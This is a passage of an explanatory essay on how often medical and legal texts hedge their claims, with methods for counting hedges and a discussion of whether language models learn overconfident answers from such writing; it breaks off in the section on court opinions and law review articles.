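# Hedging and certainty in medical, legal and financial texts used to train language models

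## What is hedging, and how is it counted?

Hedging is the use of words that lower a writer's commitment to a claim. A doctor who writes that a lump "may be" a cyst has hedged, and so has a lawyer who calls a clause "probably" void. Linguists have studied hedging since the early 1970s, often in scientific articles. It has gained practical importance now that the public puts medical, legal and financial questions to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to write by predicting text. These models often give one confident answer to a question on which a careful professional would hesitate. One possible explanation is that they learned this confidence from professional writing. Testing that explanation requires first measuring how cautious professional writing is, which means counting its hedges.

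A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim. A booster, such as "clearly" or "certainly", raises it. A claim with neither is a plain statement.

| | Hedge | Plain statement | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The lump may be a cyst. | The lump is a cyst. | The lump is clearly a cyst. |
| Law | The clause is probably void. | The clause is void. | The clause is undoubtedly void. |
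| Finance | Revenue could fall next year. | Revenue will fall next year. | Revenue will certainly fall next year. |

### Why a missing hedge matters

Readers usually take a plain statement as certain rather than neutral. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured this tendency in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They gave 25 people in the United States 106 questions each about the capitals of countries, using the hardest ones from a quiz site so that few participants would know the answers. For each question, participants saw only the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

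Participants relied on plain openings almost as often as boosted ones (86.3% versus 89.4% of the time), but on hedged openings only 9.5% of the time. They didn't see any answers, so they had little besides the wording to go on.

Reliance varied widely around these averages, depending on the phrase. Many of the hedged openings were heavy, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", which 4% of participants relied on. Lighter phrases were relied on more often, with 44% for "I think it's" and 68% for "It is likely it's", though only 24% for "It is probable it's", which means much the same. Each percentage is based on about 25 choices, so some of the gap between "likely" and "probable" could be chance. Still, professionals mostly hedge lightly, so the 9.5% figure probably overstates the effect of a single "likely" in a consultant's letter on a reader's trust.

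A second stage used three new groups of 25, who played 50 rounds with feedback. Participants earned a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin worded its right answers confidently and hedged its wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. Marvin gave another group five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Those participants chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, although Marvin's wording was accurate again by then. Needless hedging did less lasting damage. The group that received five hedged right answers chose correctly 66% of the time early on and 98% afterwards.

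These findings come from small groups of people answering trivia questions with nothing at stake. People reading about their own diagnosis have more reason to check what they read, but may be less able to. The size of the effect may differ in a clinic or a law office, but its direction is hard to attribute to the study conditions. A model that drops its hedges will therefore sound certain even if it never uses words like "definitely".

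### The imitation account

A language model is trained in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge corpus, while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The resulting base model continues whatever text a user gives it, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, depending on the sort of page the prompt resembles. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. They usually train it on example conversations and then use preference tuning, in which human or automated raters compare responses and further training makes the model produce the kind they prefer.

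A genre is a kind of text with a shared purpose and shared habits of wording, such as the research article or the court opinion. Pretraining rewards a model for picking up these habits. This leads to the imitation account, which is that models answer professional questions without hedging because the professional texts they learned from don't hedge.

In an early related study, *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added hedges such as "I think it's" and boosters such as "I'm certain it's" to trivia questions and gave them to OpenAI's models of the time. GPT-3, a base model, answered 47% correctly on average after a hedge and 40% after a booster, the opposite of what one would expect if it treated certainty as a sign of knowledge. The researchers then found that on question-and-answer websites in a popular pretraining dataset, hedges appeared more often in answers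 and boosters more often in questions. They suggested that the models were mimicking how people use these phrases without drawing on any real measure of doubt. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, since the experiment varied the wording of the prompts and scored whether the answers were correct. The models are also now several generations old.

Spelled out, the account makes three claims:

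1. The source genres state their answers flatly.
2. Enough of this writing reaches the model to shape how it writes.
3. The model still reproduces that wording when it answers a question, after all the later training.

The claim that language models learn overconfidence from professional texts depends on how often those texts hedge, how much of the corpus they make up, and whether their influence survives preference tuning. If medical journals hedge in every other sentence, a model trained on them has few unhedged statements to copy. If they hedge less but make up a small share of the corpus, the model more likely learned overconfidence from some other kind of writing. Even if a base model imitates its sources perfectly, preference tuning might overwrite the result, and Zhou, Hwang and colleagues trace overconfidence roughly to that stage.

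### Few hedges, no conditions, one answer

People use "flat" in at least three senses. A flat answer may contain few hedges, state no conditions, or give only one possibility when several are open.

Scoring replies by how many hedges they contain can rank a less useful reply above a more useful one. A patient who describes a headache might be told, "This is probably a migraine." The hedge "probably" shows that the writer isn't sure, but the reply gives only one answer and doesn't tell the patient what else it could be or how to find out. Another reply might be, "This is a migraine if it lasts all day and a cluster headache if it is over within three hours." This reply has no hedge and is medically rough, but it is far more useful to the patient because it names an alternative and explains how to tell the two apart.

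The second reply is a conditional answer, which means it names what the answer depends on. Here that is how long the pain lasts, but it could also be the jurisdiction, the patient's history or the time horizon of an investment. The first reply is a single-answer response, which gives one answer and names no alternative or condition, even if it hedges. "The non-compete clause is probably void" is also a single-answer response. "In California the clause is void" sounds more definite, but it is a conditional answer because it names the jurisdiction, so a reader in Texas can see that it doesn't apply to them.

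Frequent hedging does not show that a model has considered another answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and studied the written reasoning that three models produced before their verdicts. QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, hedged the most, at 3.91 hedges per 100 words. It was also the most likely to take a side early, doing so within the first third of its analysis, before weighing both parties, in 68% of cases. It seriously tested its own verdict in only 14% of cases, compared with 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025 that hedged less.

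This limits what the linguistic literature can settle, because nearly all of it counts hedges and boosters. Those counts are direct evidence about the first kind of flatness but only indirect evidence about the other two. For example, a model trained on a genre full of hedges could still learn to give one answer at a time.

### What linguists have meant by a hedge

The meaning of "hedge" has changed a lot since the term entered linguistics. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, used it for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was interested in the logic of categories with blurred edges. Borrowing from fuzzy set theory, he treated membership in a category as a matter of degree, from 0 to 1. By his own rough estimate, an American man of 5 feet 7 inches is tall to degree 0.3 and one of 5 feet 11 to degree 0.8. A hedge changes how these degrees count. "Sort of" raises the degree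 for middling cases and excludes clear ones, so a penguin is sort of a bird but a robin, which is clearly a bird, is not. Lakoff also counted "very" and "really" as hedges, because they too adjust the fit between a thing and a category. Most later researchers would call them boosters or intensifiers.

Lakoff's hedges mostly change the content of a claim. *On hedging in physician-physician discourse* (Prince, Frader and Bosk, 1982), a study of how doctors in a paediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another, added a kind that changes the speaker's relation to the claim. In "His feet were sort of blue", the hedge is what the paper called an approximator, because it changes what the speaker is claiming about the feet. "I think his feet were blue" contains a shield, which leaves the claim intact but lowers the speaker's commitment to it. Some shields express the speaker's own doubt, while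 others hand responsibility to someone else, as in "According to her estimates". The second sort should be common in professional writing, where a radiologist reports, a plaintiff alleges and an analyst forecasts. These shields are hard to count because "The radiologist reports a fracture" may express the writer's doubt or only identify who looked.

Some linguists have not found the division useful. *Hedging*, the introduction to a collection of studies on the subject, endorses a critic's view that the division can be sustained only in the abstract, and that it applies to invented sentences more than to language in use.

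Ken Hyland gives the standard account of hedging in research articles. His *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005) defines a hedge as any expression that shows either a lack of commitment to the truth of a claim or a wish not to state that commitment categorically. The second part of the definition covers writers who are privately quite sure of a claim. Hyland gives three reasons to hedge. The first is precision, since "X may cause Y" is the accurate thing to write when nobody yet knows that X causes Y. The second is self-protection, since scientists lose some reputation when their bold claims turn out to be wrong. The third is the relationship with the reader, since "We suggest that" treats fellow experts as people entitled to judge the claim, which a bald assertion does not. Salager-Meyer, in *I Think That Perhaps You Should*, sorts the literature's views of hedging in nearly the same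 way.

Writers hedge because they doubt a claim, because they want to protect their reputation, or because they want to be polite. Only the first reason concerns the state of the evidence. A hedge count combines all three, and nobody can tell from the total how much each contributes. A model that learns from such text when to write "may suggest" may have learned partly when doubt is warranted and partly when a junior author is writing for senior ones.

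### Counting with a word list

The commonest method is the word list. A researcher draws up a list of hedges, has a computer find every match in a collection of texts, and divides by the length of the texts:

rate = (matches ÷ total words) × 1,000

Researchers divide the number of hedges by the length of the text because longer texts contain more of everything. In Hyland's sample of 56 research articles from eight disciplines, philosophy articles averaged 137 hedges each, nearly four times as many as the 36 in physics articles. But the philosophy articles were also much longer. They contained 18.5 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 9.6 in physics, so philosophers hedged about twice as often. The average across all eight disciplines was 14.6 per 1,000 words.

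Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe their procedure in unusual detail. Their hedges are "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain", and all forms of "seem" and "appear". Their boosters are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely". The program matches whole words, so it does not also count "maybe" as "may", and it skips texts of under 20 words. It ignores a match if "not", "no", "never" or a similar word is among the three words before it. The score is boosters minus hedges per 100 words, so tentative texts score below zero.

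The researchers also excluded some words from the count. Their material consisted of explanations that language models had written for their own verdicts, where "would" and "should" expressed obligation or hypothesis. They excluded "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", which they had considered as possible ways of softening a verdict, after reading 200 occurrences and finding no true hedges. In these explanations, the words expressed moral judgment ("Your reaction is reasonable"), not doubt about facts.

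Here is an invented letter of 60 words from a chest clinic to a family doctor:

> Thank you for referring Mrs Hale to our chest clinic. Her cough is probably viral, and the X-ray is not clearly abnormal. She may return to work on Monday. Perhaps you could repeat her blood count in two weeks. We cannot rule out asthma. Antibiotics will not help, and she should stop taking the ones that she bought on holiday.

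Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list gives the following results.

| Words in the letter | Result from the list | Function in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| "probably viral" | one hedge | lowers commitment to the diagnosis: a true hedge |
| "not clearly abnormal" | one booster, which the negation rule removes | leaves some doubt about the X-ray: in effect a hedge |
| "may return to work" | one hedge | gives permission |
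| "Perhaps you could repeat" | two hedges | makes a request polite |
| "cannot rule out asthma" | nothing | keeps a second diagnosis open: a true hedge |

Using the list, the program counts four hedges, or 67 per 1,000 words. A human reader who applies the definition finds three, or 50 per 1,000. Only "probably" appears in both counts, although the totals are fairly close, so three of the program's four matches are false and it misses two of the three real hedges. One of the missed hedges is the only phrase in the letter that gives the doctor another diagnosis to consider.

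The negation rule stops the program from counting "clearly" in the letter's phrase "not clearly abnormal" as a booster, which would be plainly wrong. The program instead leaves the phrase out of the count, which is better but still not right, because the phrase is a cautious way to describe an X-ray.

The letter is a harsh test because it has only sixty words, and more of them are easy to miscount than in most texts. In a corpus of a million words, some errors cancel out, but those caused by a genre's habits don't, because they all skew the count in the same direction. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge the main weaknesses: the program doesn't distinguish between senses of a word, it only partly captures multi-word expressions, and a word list tuned to moral judgments may not suit other material.

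A researcher can reduce the errors by building the list from the texts being studied. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues did this to classify the responses of nine models. They read the output, wrote search patterns for the phrases they saw, checked random samples of 100 matches by hand and revised the patterns. They needed six rounds to get accuracy above 90%, and ended with 76 boosters and 105 hedges, many of them whole phrases such as "I cannot say for certain". They warned that anyone working on different text might still have to adapt the scheme.

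### Counting by hand, and counting by model

People can tell whether a word expresses permission or doubt, so the alternative to a word list is to have them read the text and mark the hedges. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024) did this with 63 spoken retellings of a Road Runner cartoon in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*. They first wrote a codebook defining what counts as a hedge. For instance, "like" is a hedge in "he like went over" but not in a comparison. One researcher then marked up the whole collection, and a trained assistant independently marked a tenth of it to check whether two people following the same rules got the same result.

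The usual measure of that is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa discounts a lot of chance agreement here because only about 4% of the words in the retellings belonged to hedges. Two people who each marked 4% of the words at random would still agree on roughly 92% of them, since both would leave most words unmarked. Paige and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.985, where 1 is perfect agreement.

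Such a figure shows that the rules were clear, but individual annotations could still be wrong. Paige and colleagues later used the same annotations to train BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to find hedges. They then examined 100 of the cases where its output differed from the annotations, and decided that the human annotation was wrong in 34. In some of these, the annotator had missed an "and stuff". Others had no clear answer. In "he just hits the ground", "just" may soften the statement or may mean that he does nothing else, and nobody can tell which without hearing the speaker's intonation. Annotation is also slow, so hand-annotated collections tend to be small.

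Researchers increasingly give a language model a definition and a few examples, ask it to list the hedges or rate the certainty of a passage, and compare a sample of the results with human judgments. In 2024 this worked badly for individual words. Given three examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 85% of the hedges in the cartoon retellings, but only 61% of what it marked was a hedge. More than half of the false alarms that Paige and colleagues examined were hesitations such as "uh", which their codebook excluded. BERT, which they had trained for the task, found 93% of the hedges, and 88% of what it marked was correct. Models have improved enormously since then, so those percentages are out of date. Researchers still need to check a sample by hand, if only because they disagree about what a hedge is and a model has to follow one definition among several.

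Model ratings can cover features that word lists can't, such as whether a text names an alternative or takes a side before weighing the evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate whether each piece of reasoning took a stance early. Its ratings agreed with those of human readers in 87% of 99 sampled cases, for a kappa of 0.71. When they instead searched for the first phrase that took a stance, only 8.9% of the texts seemed to take one early, compared with 58.3% in Gemini's ratings. Most of that gap arose because they had searched the first 15% of the whole text, much of which was a summary of the story. When they searched the first third of the analysis instead, the figure was 58.2%.

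### Why rates from different studies don't line up

Hyland reports two hedging rates for biology from his own work. In his study of 26 articles on cell and molecular biology, hedging took up more than one word in 50, or over 20 per 1,000. In his eight-discipline study, the rate for biology was 13.6 per 1,000 words. The first rate is about 50% higher, though both come from the same genre. The studies used different articles and may also have used different units. Someone who counts expressions would count "it seems likely that" as one hedge, while someone who counts words would count it as several words.

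The differences between researchers are larger. "Would" is among the three most common hedges in Hyland's eight-discipline study, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva don't count it. Taken literally, Lakoff's list would make "very" a hedge. Paige and colleagues count "like", "just" and even the ending of "circley", and they find about 43 hedge words per 1,000 in retellings of Road Runner cartoons, three times Hyland's average for research articles. Because the two studies count different things, this doesn't show that the people retelling the cartoons were three times as unsure as scientists. Hedging in the same retellings could also be reported as 26%, the share of transcript lines with at least one hedge. Neither figure can be converted into the other without the original data.

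According to *Hedging*, words become hedges only in context, so no clear-cut list is possible and every researcher has to decide what to count. A hedging rate therefore means little on its own, and the ratio between two rates from a single study is much more informative. If the same person applies the same list to two genres and finds twice as many hedges in one, the quirks of the list affect both counts.

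Counting hedges with a word list may not produce equal errors in medical and legal texts. "May" is usually a hedge in a research article on heart disease, but in a lease it gives someone a right, as in "the tenant may keep a cat" or "the landlord may inspect the boiler". A single list applied to both kinds of text would make the legal ones look more uncertain than they are, and the only way to correct this is for someone to read a sample of the matches from each.

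## How much do medical texts hedge?

Biomedical research articles contain a hedge in roughly one sentence in five, mostly in the discussion section, where researchers interpret their results. Textbooks probably hedge much less, but hardly anyone has counted. This lack of research is a problem because textbooks resemble a model's answer to a patient more than other medical texts do. Both explain established knowledge to someone who knows less.

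### Research articles

In the best-known count, Salager-Meyer (1994) identified hedges by hand in 15 research papers and case reports from five leading journals. She decided from the context whether each candidate was a hedge, then calculated the hedges in each section as a percentage of its words. According to Marta's *Fundamental Contributions to Research on Hedges in Written Academic Discourse* (2018), the articles dated from 1980 to 1990 and came from journals such as *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

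In the research papers, discussion sections had the most hedges and methods sections the fewest. If the sections didn't differ, a gap that large would turn up in about one in a thousand samples. In case reports, which describe one or a few patients, the account of the case itself had the fewest hedges, but that result falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.071).

The amount of hedging in each section depends on its purpose. "We recruited 671 infants" reports something the researchers did, so they have little reason to hedge. In the discussion, they explain what the results mean, and other experts may disagree, so "may" and "suggest" are common. Introductions contain hedges too. Salager-Meyer observes that these often describe earlier research, since presenting the existing evidence as uncertain helps justify a new study.

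Her broad definition of a hedge included approximators such as "roughly" and "often", and emotional intensifiers such as "surprisingly" and "particularly encouraging". Peter Crompton, another linguist, objected that the intensifiers didn't fit her own account of hedging. According to Marta, he proposed counting a claim as hedged if the writer could restate it with more commitment. By this test, "The drug may work" is hedged because the writer could have written "The drug works", but "Surprisingly, the drug works" isn't, because removing "surprisingly" wouldn't strengthen the writer's commitment.

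The objection about intensifiers is minor, because three other categories accounted for over 90% of her hedges. Approximators are a bigger problem. They were the main kind of hedge in the methods sections, where a phrase like "about 5 ml" describes the precision of a measurement and has little to do with doubt. If she had left them out, the gap in hedging between the methods and discussion sections would probably have been wider.

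Other researchers have found the same concentration in discussion sections. Adams Smith (1984) counted one authorial comment on the truth of a claim every 3.7 lines in medical writing, but one every 2.2 lines in discussion sections. In *Lexical Verbs of Epistemic Modality in Academic Written English*, Szczygłowska (2022) found that medical authors used fewer verbs expressing a degree of certainty than psychologists did, but that both groups used them most in discussions.

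### One sentence in five

The best figures for the share of sentences with a hedge come from the BioScope corpus, a collection of biomedical texts that Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues built to train software to recognise uncertainty (*The BioScope corpus*, 2008). Two linguists independently marked every word that left open whether something was true, and a third settled their disagreements.

| | Full papers | Abstracts | Radiology reports |
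|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 9 | 1,273 | 1,954 |
| Sentences | 2,670 | 11,871 | 6,383 |
| Sentences with a hedge | 19.4% | 17.7% | 13.4% |

Only the radiology reports are strictly medical. The nine papers are on biology, five from a fruit-fly database and four from a bioinformatics journal, so applying "one in five" to clinical research is an extrapolation. John Skelton, whom Salager-Meyer cites, reported a higher figure, with comments on the status of a claim in between a third and a half of all sentences in both the arts and the sciences. His category is wider than hedging, which probably explains much of the difference.

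An average over the whole article hides how unevenly hedges are distributed. Hyland found that over 80% of the hedges in molecular biology articles were in the discussion. Suppose an article has 100 sentences, 30 of them in the discussion. If 19 sentences contain a hedge and 15 of those are in the discussion, then half of the discussion sentences contain a hedge, compared with 4 of the other 70. This rough estimate combines two studies and guesses the length of the discussion, but the contrast would remain with quite different guesses.

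Most statements in research articles are unhedged, but most of those report what somebody did or measured. Researchers often hedge when they address questions a patient would ask, such as whether a treatment helps. Research articles are therefore an unlikely source of language models' unhedged medical answers.

### Abstracts

An abstract has fewer hedges than the article it summarises, though the size of the difference depends on what one counts. In *Modal Frequency in English Scientific Texts*, Piqué-Angordans and Andreu-Besó (1999) used a computer to count modal verbs in 13,131 medical abstracts (about 2.5 million words), 20 health-science articles, and a set of texts in linguistics and literary criticism.

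Their list included "must", "will" and "need", which are seldom hedges, but one can calculate a separate rate for "may", "might" and "could" from their published counts.

| Per 1,000 words | Medical abstracts | Health-science articles | Linguistics and literary criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| All modal verbs | 5.4 | 11.9 | 12.7 |
| "May", "might" and "could" | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

(The paper gives 11.6 for the articles, but its own totals, 920 modals in 77,497 words, come to 11.9.)

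Abstracts use terms from the full list less than half as often as articles do, and terms from the short list nearly two-thirds as often. The short list also changes how medicine compares with literary criticism. Critics use slightly more modal verbs overall, but many of theirs express obligation or prediction. Medical researchers use the three that usually express possibility much more often than critics do.

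In BioScope the gap between abstracts and full papers is smaller still. One likely reason is that its annotators also marked verbs such as "suggest" and "indicate", which authors often use in the last sentence of an abstract. Much of an abstract is methods and results, which contain few hedges in the full article too, so a low rate of hedging doesn't prove that abstracts overstate their findings.

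### Editorials, reviews and case reports

Among the other journal genres, Salager-Meyer finds the most hedging in editorials and review articles, less in research papers, and the least in case reports. She argues that writers hedge more as their claims become more general. A reviewer who draws a conclusion about all adults from conflicting studies has to be careful. A case report recounts specific events, and some of these leave nothing to hedge, as in her example of a four-year-old who fell off a wall and "got up immediately and continued playing".

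A later study seems to contradict this. In *Hedging in Medical Communication*, Cosman examined 30 articles about Covid-19 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*: ten research papers, ten editorials and ten she classed as case reports. She found strings of hedges, such as "suggested the possibility", most often in the case reports.

But many of the sentences she quotes from these case reports compare diagnostic tests, summarise trials or report what guidelines advise, rather than describe a patient. Articles like that are effectively reviews, even if they open with a patient, so they should be heavily hedged on Salager-Meyer's scale. The disagreement is probably over what counts as a case report.

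### Clinical notes

The radiology reports in BioScope have the lowest share of sentences with a hedge, at 13.4%. Their sentences are also much shorter than those in biology papers (one complete example is "Negative chest radiograph"), so counting by sentence makes their hedges look sparse. Vincze and colleagues marked 1,189 hedges in 6,383 radiology sentences and 714 in 2,670 sentences from full biology papers. If the radiologists averaged 10 words a sentence and the biologists 25, the rates would be 19 and 11 hedges per 1,000 words, and the order would reverse. Those sentence lengths are only illustrative, but they show that the ranking by sentence is weak evidence that radiologists are surer of themselves than biologists.

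The annotators marked the word "or" as a hedge 98% of the time in the radiology reports, compared with 9% in the biology abstracts. Biologists usually use "or" to list things, while a radiologist who writes "viral or reactive airways disease" can't tell from the image which one the patient has. The annotators also marked "cannot be excluded" as a hedge.

Radiologists often hedge by naming the other possibility, so a model that closely imitated their reports would give more than one answer to questions like these.

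But radiology may be a special case. A radiologist usually interprets an image for another doctor, who will examine the patient and decide what to do, so leaving two diagnoses open is part of the job. A surgeon describing an operation has much less reason to hedge. The 13.4% figure comes from one collection of radiology reports, so it isn't a reliable rate for clinical notes in general.

### Has medical writing become more certain?

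The longest historical record comes from the *British Medical Journal*. *Writers' uncertainty in scientific and popular biomedical articles* (Bongelli, Riccioni and colleagues, 2019) analysed 80 of its articles from 1840 to 2007, along with newer articles from the same journal and from the popular magazine *Discover*. The researchers marked each expression of uncertainty and the words it qualified. In "perhaps we may have acted unwisely", for instance, the doubt applies to the whole claim about having acted unwisely.

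Measured this way, uncertainty takes up about 20% of the words in the 80 articles. The share varies between 16% and 23% across four periods, with no statistically significant trend. The articles contain 2,808 expressions of uncertainty, or about 15 per 1,000 words. That is close to Hyland's average for research articles, although the two counts include different things.

First-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I think" or "in my opinion", did decline, from 16% of uncertainty expressions in 1840–1880 to 3% in 1961–2007. In 1908 a doctor wrote of a patient, "I am inclined to think that she owes her recovery" to the milk in her abdomen, which he supposed had diluted the toxins. A modern author would write "the findings suggest" instead of "I am inclined to think".

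Part of this decline comes from a change in what the journal printed. Twelve of the 20 earliest articles were clinical cases, usually by one doctor writing about his own patients. None of the 20 latest were clinical cases, and half were original research, in which first-person doubt is rarer. The samples are also small, with only 13 first-person expressions in the last period.

There is therefore little evidence that medical writing has grown more confident, though it has grown less personal. Modern journals still contain plenty of expressions of doubt for a model to learn from, but these are phrased as doubt about "these results", and doctors hardly ever admit to being unsure.

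### Textbooks and settled knowledge

Medical writers stop hedging a claim once the profession accepts it, as two sentences quoted by Salager-Meyer show. In one, researchers write that their analyses "indicate" that larger amounts of fish oil "can" help people with untreated high blood pressure. They hedge because the claim is new and other experts might reject it. "Influenza is the most important viral infection of the respiratory tract" has no hedge because experts already accept it.

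Hedging an established fact would mislead readers. Writing in a textbook that influenza "may be" a viral infection would imply that somebody seriously doubts it. Greg Myers, who studied politeness in scientific articles, concluded in 1989 that if a sentence in an article looks like a claim but has no hedge, it is probably not reporting anything new.

Hedging can also decline across a whole field. Poole, Gnann and Hahn-Powell (2019) studied biochemistry articles on chemotaxis (the movement of cells towards or away from a chemical) from 1972 to 2017. Over that period, hedges became rarer and boosters more common. They attributed this to researchers having reached a shared understanding of how chemotaxis works.

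There is good reason to expect few hedges in textbooks, since they consist largely of accepted claims, but the direct evidence is very limited. Kourilová (1993) compared five research articles with two textbook chapters, using 50,000 words of each. Piqué-Angordans and Andreu-Besó cite her for a different point, that modal verbs in medical writing mostly express possibility rather than obligation. Even a perfect count of hedges in two chapters would only show how a few people wrote over thirty years ago. The count would also depend heavily on the chapters' topics, since far more is uncertain about chronic fatigue syndrome than about the anatomy of the hand.

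Textbook writers do use words that look like hedges. A typical sentence in a medical textbook is "Fever is present in about a third of cases", and Salager-Meyer counts "about" as a hedge. But the writer may be quite sure of the sentence, which describes variation among patients, only some of whom have a fever. A doctor who applies it to a patient with the disease has to turn it into a probability, because nobody knows in advance whether that patient will have a fever.

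A textbook can describe a disease without hedging and be right because its claims are general, whereas a patient asks about their own case. For imitation to make a model's answer too certain, the model would have to carry the tone of "Influenza is a viral infection" over to "You have influenza", a diagnosis that textbooks don't make. Imitation could cause that mistake, but a low hedging rate in textbooks isn't enough to show that it did.

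### Guidelines and their code

Clinical guidelines tell doctors what to do, and many of them express doubt in a fixed code. The most widely used system, GRADE, rates two things separately. One is the strength of the recommendation. A panel writes "we recommend" when it thinks nearly all patients in a group should have the treatment, and "we suggest" when the right choice depends more on the patient's circumstances and preferences. The other is the certainty of the evidence, which the panel rates as high, moderate, low or very low. Here is an invented pair:

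- We recommend drug A for adults with severe asthma (strong recommendation, moderate-certainty evidence).
- We suggest drug B for adults with severe asthma (conditional recommendation, low-certainty evidence).

A doctor who knows how guidelines word their advice will see a large difference between these two sentences. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's word list contains neither "suggest" nor "low-certainty", so searching for its words would find no hedge in either sentence. Adding "suggest" would catch the second sentence but lump together two meanings. In a research article, "our results suggest" expresses doubt about a fact. In a guideline, "we suggest" grades a piece of advice, and is close to a condition because it tells the doctor to ask what the patient wants.

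Linguists don't treat GRADE's wording consistently either. Cosman lists "recommend" as a hedge, although GRADE uses it for the stronger kind of advice. Other bodies use different words. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, for example, writes "offer" for a strong recommendation and "consider" for a weaker one.

This makes the doubt in guidelines easy to lose. A person or model that rewrites "we suggest drug B" as "the recommended treatment is drug B" turns a weak recommendation into a strong one.

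### One drug in five genres

Cosman's examples include several statements about remdesivir, an antiviral drug that doctors gave to patients with Covid-19. The table lists four of them from most to least qualified and adds an invented textbook sentence. The four come from different articles and describe slightly different effects, so they aren't successive versions of one sentence, and the order doesn't show when they were written.

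| Genre | Statement about remdesivir | Qualifications left |
|---|---|---|
| Trial report, discussion | The findings "suggest" that it "may" reduce the burden of disease. | Two hedges |
| Editorial | It is "likely to be most effective in early Covid-19". | One hedge and the stage of the disease |
| Review (one of Cosman's "case reports") | Data from over 1,000 patients with severe Covid-19 "showed" that it "reduced time to clinical recovery". | The evidence and the severity of the disease |
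| Guidelines, as another such article reports them | They "recommend" it for hospitalised patients with severe Covid-19. | The group of patients |
| Textbook (invented) | Remdesivir speeds recovery from Covid-19. | None |

The hedges are dropped first, which does little harm if later trials confirm the effect, but leaving out the group of patients does harm even then. The trial report that Cosman quotes found signs of greater benefit in less severely ill patients, and it warned that follow-up of one of the sickest groups may have been too short to judge. A reader who saw only the invented textbook sentence would not know that the benefit might depend on how ill the patient is.

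A better textbook author might write, "Remdesivir speeds recovery mainly in patients who are not yet critically ill." That sentence has no more hedges than the invented one, but it keeps the qualification a doctor choosing a treatment most needs, that the benefit depends on how ill the patient is.

### A ranking of the medical genres

Comparisons made within single studies support a partial ranking, from most to least hedged.

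| Place | Genre | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Editorials and review articles | Salager-Meyer found more hedges in them than in research papers or case reports. |
| 2 | Research articles | They come between reviews and case reports on her scale, with most of their hedges in the discussion. |
| 3, in no known order | Abstracts | They fall below full articles in the counts by Piqué-Angordans and Andreu-Besó and, narrowly, in BioScope. |
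| 3, in no known order | Case reports | They fall below research articles on Salager-Meyer's scale. |
| Probably last | Textbooks | This rests on the argument about settled knowledge, without a usable count. |
| No place yet | Radiology reports | They have the fewest hedges per sentence in BioScope, but perhaps not per word. |
| No place yet | Guidelines | They grade their advice in a code that ordinary hedge counts don't capture. |

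## How much do legal texts hedge?

Judges and law professors use "may", "might" and "could" about as often as medical researchers do. But a ruling has to be definite, so judges mostly use these words in other parts of an opinion, for instance when describing an argument they are about to reject. Lawyers hedge their conclusions mainly when they advise clients, and the public rarely sees that advice.

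### Why the purpose of a text matters

A judge has to decide a case even when the evidence is close. In most civil cases, the side with the burden of proof only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. Once it has done so, the court treats the account as fact. A judge who thinks it 60% likely that a driver ran a red light will find that he ran it, and the written judgment may express no doubt about it.

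Judges also write for other courts, which have to apply the decision to later cases, so handbooks advise judges to sound sure. *The (Dis)Advantage of Certainty* (Corley and Wedeking, 2014) quotes one handbook that tells judges to "be definite" and a guide that warns law clerks against being tentative when they draft opinions.

A lawyer writing a brief, one side's written argument to a court, has even less reason to express doubt. One manual that Corley and Wedeking cite advises advocates to make the judge feel there is no choice. A dissenting judge, who explains why the majority is wrong, is in a similar position, because a dissent doesn't bind anyone and can only have an effect by persuading later judges or the public.

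Some other legal writers have more use for hedges. In a predictive memorandum, a lawyer tells a colleague or client how a court would probably rule, and a client who hears only "you will win" may turn down a good settlement. In law review articles, scholars often propose answers to questions that courts have not settled. Legal textbook writers mostly state settled rules, so they have as little reason to hedge as medical textbook writers.

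Two lawyers who know the same law and facts may word their answers quite differently, depending on whether they are arguing the case, deciding it or advising on it.

### Court opinions and law reviews

The linguist Holly Vass has made the most detailed comparisons of American court opinions with law review articles. For *Socio-cognitive aspects of hedging in two legal discourse genres* (2004), she read five US Supreme Court majority opinions and five articles, about 50,000 words in all, and judged each possible hedge in context. She found more hedging in the articles but didn't publish rates.

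Vass also found that academics and justices hedged for different reasons. Academics hedged partly to protect themselves in case their predictions were wrong. Justices sometimes hedged a counter-argument to make their own argument look stronger. An opinion she quotes elsewhere contains the words "Even if the legislature somehow could authorize the court", where the tentative "somehow could" casts doubt on the other side's claim.

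In *Perfect Worlds and Reasonable Men*, Vass's larger count covers 20 law review articles and 73 Supreme Court decisions, 1.27 million words in total. She searched them for a list of likely hedges and found about 30% more in the articles than in the decisions. The most common words on her list together occur roughly 18 times per 1,000 words in the articles and 13 times in the decisions. These totals include every use of "general" and "consider", many of which aren't hedges, so they are too high to compare with Hyland's average of 14.6 for research articles.

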